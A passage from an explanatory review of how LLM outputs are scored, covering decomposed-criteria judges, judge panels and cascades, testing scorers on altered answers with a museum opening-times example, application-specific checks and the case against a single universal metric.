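DeCE's scores correlated with expert scores at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave one overall score and 0.12 for BLEU. However, the expert scores were also F2 values, which the experts produced by checking criteria and factual accuracy. This favours DeCE over a judge that gave a general impression. The comparison also covers only 20 questions, with five models' answers to each and one expert per answer.

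DeCE's precision score, like any check against an incomplete reference, can penalize correct details that the reference omits. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median recall of about 1 and a median precision of about 0.42, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that it was sometimes inaccurate. But many of the elements the reference didn't support could be true. Yu and colleagues also note that legal questions often have valid citations beyond those in the reference.

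*SCAN* (2025) found a smaller benefit from separate criteria, which raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy as a judge from 57% to 61%. Drawing the criteria from a comparison of several models' answers and adding a baseline answer raised accuracy to 70%, so most of the gain came from giving the judge more to compare.

The studies disagree partly because they split the grading differently. DeCE draws new criteria from each reference answer, while the RAND study got its weighted criteria by splitting one general rubric and tuned the weights on artificial examples. The RAND biology test, however, had separate items for each question, and checking them one at a time improved three of the five judges, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. But the same approach made all five judges worse on the DNA orders. Separate criteria seem most promising when they are specific to the question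 and the judge performs poorly with a long prompt.

### Panels and cascades

Taking a vote among several unreliable judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and Kohli's nine judges often made the same ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation, would do better. They compared two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges on 5,003 verdicts from nine datasets with human labels.

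They took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets, 84 in total, and looked at the three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items.

| Decision model | LLM verdicts that repeated the error | Expected if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected rates already account for how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong verdict on other items with the same criterion and label. But some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the labels. Among items rated by several people, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors.

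The panel's votes did not reliably beat its most accurate single judge in any of the paper's test conditions. Kohli also found that adding judges and using better voting rules helped little. The first five judges supplied 90% of the panel's independent information, and methods that gave better judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

A panel can still be useful when the developer doesn't know which judge is best. On Kohli's main dataset, the panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the average judge. Finding the best judge requires human labels, and a developer who has them can use that judge instead of a panel.

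Rao and Callison-Burch also tested cascades, which accept a cheap judge's high-confidence verdicts and send the remaining cases to a more expensive judge. Cascades did little for accuracy. With the inexpensive LLM judges as the second stage, none beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the confidence threshold was chosen using the labels. But cascades can save money. On seven of the nine datasets, a cascade that began with Jev matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost.

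The study also shows that LLM judges can do badly on subjective ratings. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, the three LLM judges matched the human labels between 39% and 55% of the time, while a program that gave every reply the same rating matched them 60% of the time. The Decider reached 63%, but its training data included ratings from HelpSteer2.

### Testing a scorer on altered answers

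Before using a scorer, a developer can find many of its blind spots by testing it on pairs of answers, one correct and the other changed slightly to make it wrong. A good scorer accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one.

The table does this for the museum example. The right answer is "The museum opens at 11 am on Sundays", except in the first row, where it also gives the weekday time. Containment and K-Precision, with a threshold of 0.6, accept the right answers. The last row is a control, a harmless rewording that the scorer should also accept.

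| Change | Altered answer | True? | Contains "11 am" | K-Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped values | Answer C | no | pass | 1.00, pass |
| Changed number | "The museum opens at 10 am on Sundays" | no | fail | 0.86, pass |
| Negation | "The museum never opens at 11 am on Sundays" | no | pass | 0.88, pass |
| Changed day | "The museum opens at 11 am on weekdays" | no | pass | 1.00, pass |
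| Rewording | "On Sundays the doors open at eleven" | yes | fail | 0.50, fail |

Containment accepts three of the four false answers and K-Precision accepts all four, yet both reject the true rewording. Of the false answers, requiring a pass on both checks would reject only the one with the changed number, which containment already rejects.

A real test needs many pairs of each type, and the developer should report a separate false-pass rate for each type. If a scorer passes none of 50 altered answers of one type, its actual false-pass rate could still be as high as 7%, using the Wilson interval. The scorer's results on the right answers matter too, because a scorer that rejects everything has no false passes.

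Separate rates also help to predict how a scorer will treat different models:

false-pass rate on a model = sum over error types of (share of the model's errors × false-pass rate for that type)

Suppose 80% of one model's errors are changed numbers and 20% are swapped values, while another model's are 30% changed numbers and 70% swapped values. If containment behaves as it does in the table, it will accept 20% of the first model's wrong answers and 70% of the second's, inflating the second model's score much more. This prediction assumes that artificial errors are about as hard to detect as real ones of the same type, which the developer can check on a sample of real answers.

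People should review the pairs, because a small change doesn't always make an answer wrong. "The museum does not open before 11 am on Sundays" contains a negation but is true. Lee and colleagues used matched right and wrong answers in their test and had annotators review every replacement and answer. Their results are some of the best evidence for testing in pairs, because they revealed a serious weakness in judges with near-perfect accuracy on ordinary references. The right and wrong answers differed in the name they gave, so the study provides little evidence about swapped values or negation.

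The rewritten answers from Mehta and colleagues cover more types of change, but a pair test can detect only the kinds of error that the developer thought to include. It would not show that the museum's source page is out of date.

### Checks written for one application

In *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), the engineer Hamel Husain argues that generic similarity scores are "not useful" for most AI applications. He recommends instead that developers read their own system's outputs, identify what goes wrong and write a pass/fail check for each important problem.

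Husain's example is an assistant for estate agents that could make two errors a similarity score would miss. It might suggest a viewing that isn't available, which ordinary code can catch by checking the calendar. It might also confuse one type of client with another, which probably takes an LLM judge to catch.

A museum developer who had read answers like C could write a check for opening times:

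1. Split the answer at commas and at the word "and".
2. Match each time with the day in the same part, or with Sunday if that part names no day.
3. Fail the answer if any match conflicts with the museum's timetable, or if there is no time for Sunday.

This accepts A, B and D and rejects C, "9 am" and "9 am, not 11 am". It also rejects three of the four false answers in the pair test. It would still accept "The museum never opens at 11 am on Sundays", and it would reject "eleven" unless the program could read number words. The developer can fix both errors after seeing them in the test, but the program will still only be able to check opening times.

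Husain offers practical experience rather than measurements, so the evidence for this approach is weaker than the evidence for LLM judges. The checks may also cover only past failures. A new model may make different mistakes, so someone has to keep reading outputs after the checks are in place.

The main reply to Husain is that fixed scorers are cheap, repeatable and accurate when the format is narrow. LLM judges are less repeatable. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran one twice on the same 82 items, it gave the same verdict on only 71. Fixed scorers also make results easier to compare across research groups, because everyone can run the same program.

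Husain also recommends checks in ordinary code, so the two positions differ mainly on generic scores for open-ended text, where the evidence favours Husain. Husain still sees a use for similarity scores in search and in measuring how varied a system's outputs are.

### The search for one perfect metric

In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) argue that looking for one scorer that works everywhere is misguided. They review studies that compare automatic scores with human judgement and find that the results often conflict. One study of news summaries found that ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, was the weakest version of ROUGE and ROUGE-4, which counts shared four-word runs, the strongest. A later study using different data found ROUGE-1 was the best.

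They advise choosing scorers for the task and combining ones that measure different things. They recommend word overlap for short factual texts, embedding similarity for paraphrases, and LLM judges for complex texts if the developer can afford them. Word overlap needs care even on short factual texts, as the overlap score of the wrong answer "9 am" showed.

The studies' results conflict, so a scorer's good result on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another. A much better general scorer may still be possible, because some of the conflict may come from the studies' use of different texts, raters and statistics.

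How well a scorer agrees with people also depends on the quality of the systems being scored. Oliva and colleagues cite research in which automatic scores identified poor systems fairly well but were less reliable at separating medium systems from good ones. In machine translation, BLEU's agreement with people got worse when researchers removed the best systems. A developer who checked a scorer on last year's models should therefore check it again on this year's, even if the task hasn't changed.
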